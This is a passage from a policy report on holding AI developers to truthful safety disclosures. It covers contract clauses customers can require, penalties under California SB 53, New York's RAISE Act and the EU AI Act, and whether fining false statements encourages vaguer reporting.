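The last row shows that a correction duty is weak on its own. NHTSA had one, but still received a false "no updates" because nobody who knew about the crash was responsible for complying. A duty to send corrections to every recipient, assigned to a named officer, is probably the best of these options and needs no international agreement. A common filing is more useful for regular reports than for incidents, where the facts change daily.

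### What customers could require by contract

A customer can't wait for a regulator to compare accounts on its behalf, but a large one can write some of these remedies into its contract:

1. A warranty that the developer has told no regulator or other customer anything that contradicts its documentation on points relevant to the customer's use.
2. Notice within a fixed time, such as five working days, when the developer corrects any of those points for anyone else.
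3. Test results with their conditions, for the version and safeguards that the customer is actually buying.
4. Permission to show the developer's documents to regulators, and to tell other customers that a discrepancy exists.
5. A right to leave without penalty, with a refund, if a warranty turns out to be false.

The fourth is the easiest to overlook and possibly the most valuable. Without it, a customer that reports a contradiction may breach its confidentiality agreement.

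Developers will resist the first clause, since they can't easily check every conversation with every government. A warranty limited to written accounts, and to what named executives know, is more realistic. Customers should also read the limit on liability. If the contract caps damages at a year's fees of $200,000, a customer that loses $3 million because of a false safety claim can recover at most a fifteenth of that loss. A small business has little chance of negotiating these terms, but it benefits if governments and large buyers insist on them and the developer adopts them for everyone.

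### Penalties under SB 53, RAISE and the AI Act

| Law | Who brings the case | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

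None of these laws makes a contradiction an offence in itself, so an authority has to show that a particular account was false, misleading or incomplete, or that a required account is missing.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) shows a gap in the Californian scheme. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer, but the civil penalty applies only to large ones, so a smaller developer with a very capable model could break the ban without facing that penalty. Customers and harmed organisations can't sue for the penalty. Employees who assess these risks can go to court if the developer retaliates against them for reporting, but this doesn't punish the developer for the false statement.

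Before the governor signed it, New York's bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The governor and legislature then agreed to the lower figures, but older summaries still give the higher ones.

For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the Californian maximum equals about 26 minutes of revenue. The European maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is more than 3% of their turnover. Actual fines are likely to be lower, since the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

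The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026. It can begin with an informal dialogue and then send a formal request under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for a misleading answer. A developer's lawyers may reply for it, but the developer stays responsible if the reply is wrong. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond.

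The Commission doesn't have to announce its requests, so a lack of news is weak evidence that it hasn't sent any. The first visible result would probably be a published decision, possibly long after the request. A formal request also gives the Commission a recorded answer to a specific question, which it can later compare with what the developer told other authorities.

### Does punishing false statements teach developers to say less?

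Fining companies for false statements gives them a reason to say less. If every remark about catastrophic risk could be used in court, lawyers will advise executives to avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts, and to write "we assessed the risk as acceptable" where they might have given a number. The public would then lose some of the frankest accounts it has, such as OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack.

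The threat from SB 53 itself is modest. If a candid blog post carried a 2% risk of the maximum penalty, the expected cost would be $20,000, which is very little for a large developer. The law also protects reasonable statements made in good faith. Private lawsuits and bad publicity are probably stronger reasons for silence, and both existed before SB 53.

Supporters reply that large developers can't stay silent, because the law requires them to publish frameworks and risk summaries and to report critical incidents. The ban on false statements makes this required content more reliable.

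The reply holds for silence but is weaker against vagueness. A "short and plain statement" of an incident can be one sentence long. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the legislature dropped an earlier bill's requirement to disclose testing details. Delaney and colleagues call the Californian and New York laws "minimal" and say the laws leave developers much discretion over what to put in their reports on internal use. The content requirements also don't cover interviews, blog posts or meetings with foreign ministers, where saying nothing remains the safest course.

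Legislators could reduce the problem by naming the fields that developers must fill in, such as the number of attempts and the safeguards that were active, because a blank field is easier to spot than a vague paragraph. They could also make the penalty grow with time. Under a flat maximum, a developer that discovers its own mistake gains little from correcting it quickly, and the correction gives the state evidence against it. The CPUC's formula rewarded prompt disclosure by charging Cruise for each day without a full account, so a full account on day two would have reduced the penalty from $112,500 to $15,000. Both amounts were far too small to matter to a company of that size.

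The DMV suspended Cruise's permits partly because of what the company hadn't said. Its employees said very little about the dragging, though most of what they did tell regulators was true. Following a lawyer's advice to say as little as possible is much riskier where an authority can punish omissions as well as false statements.
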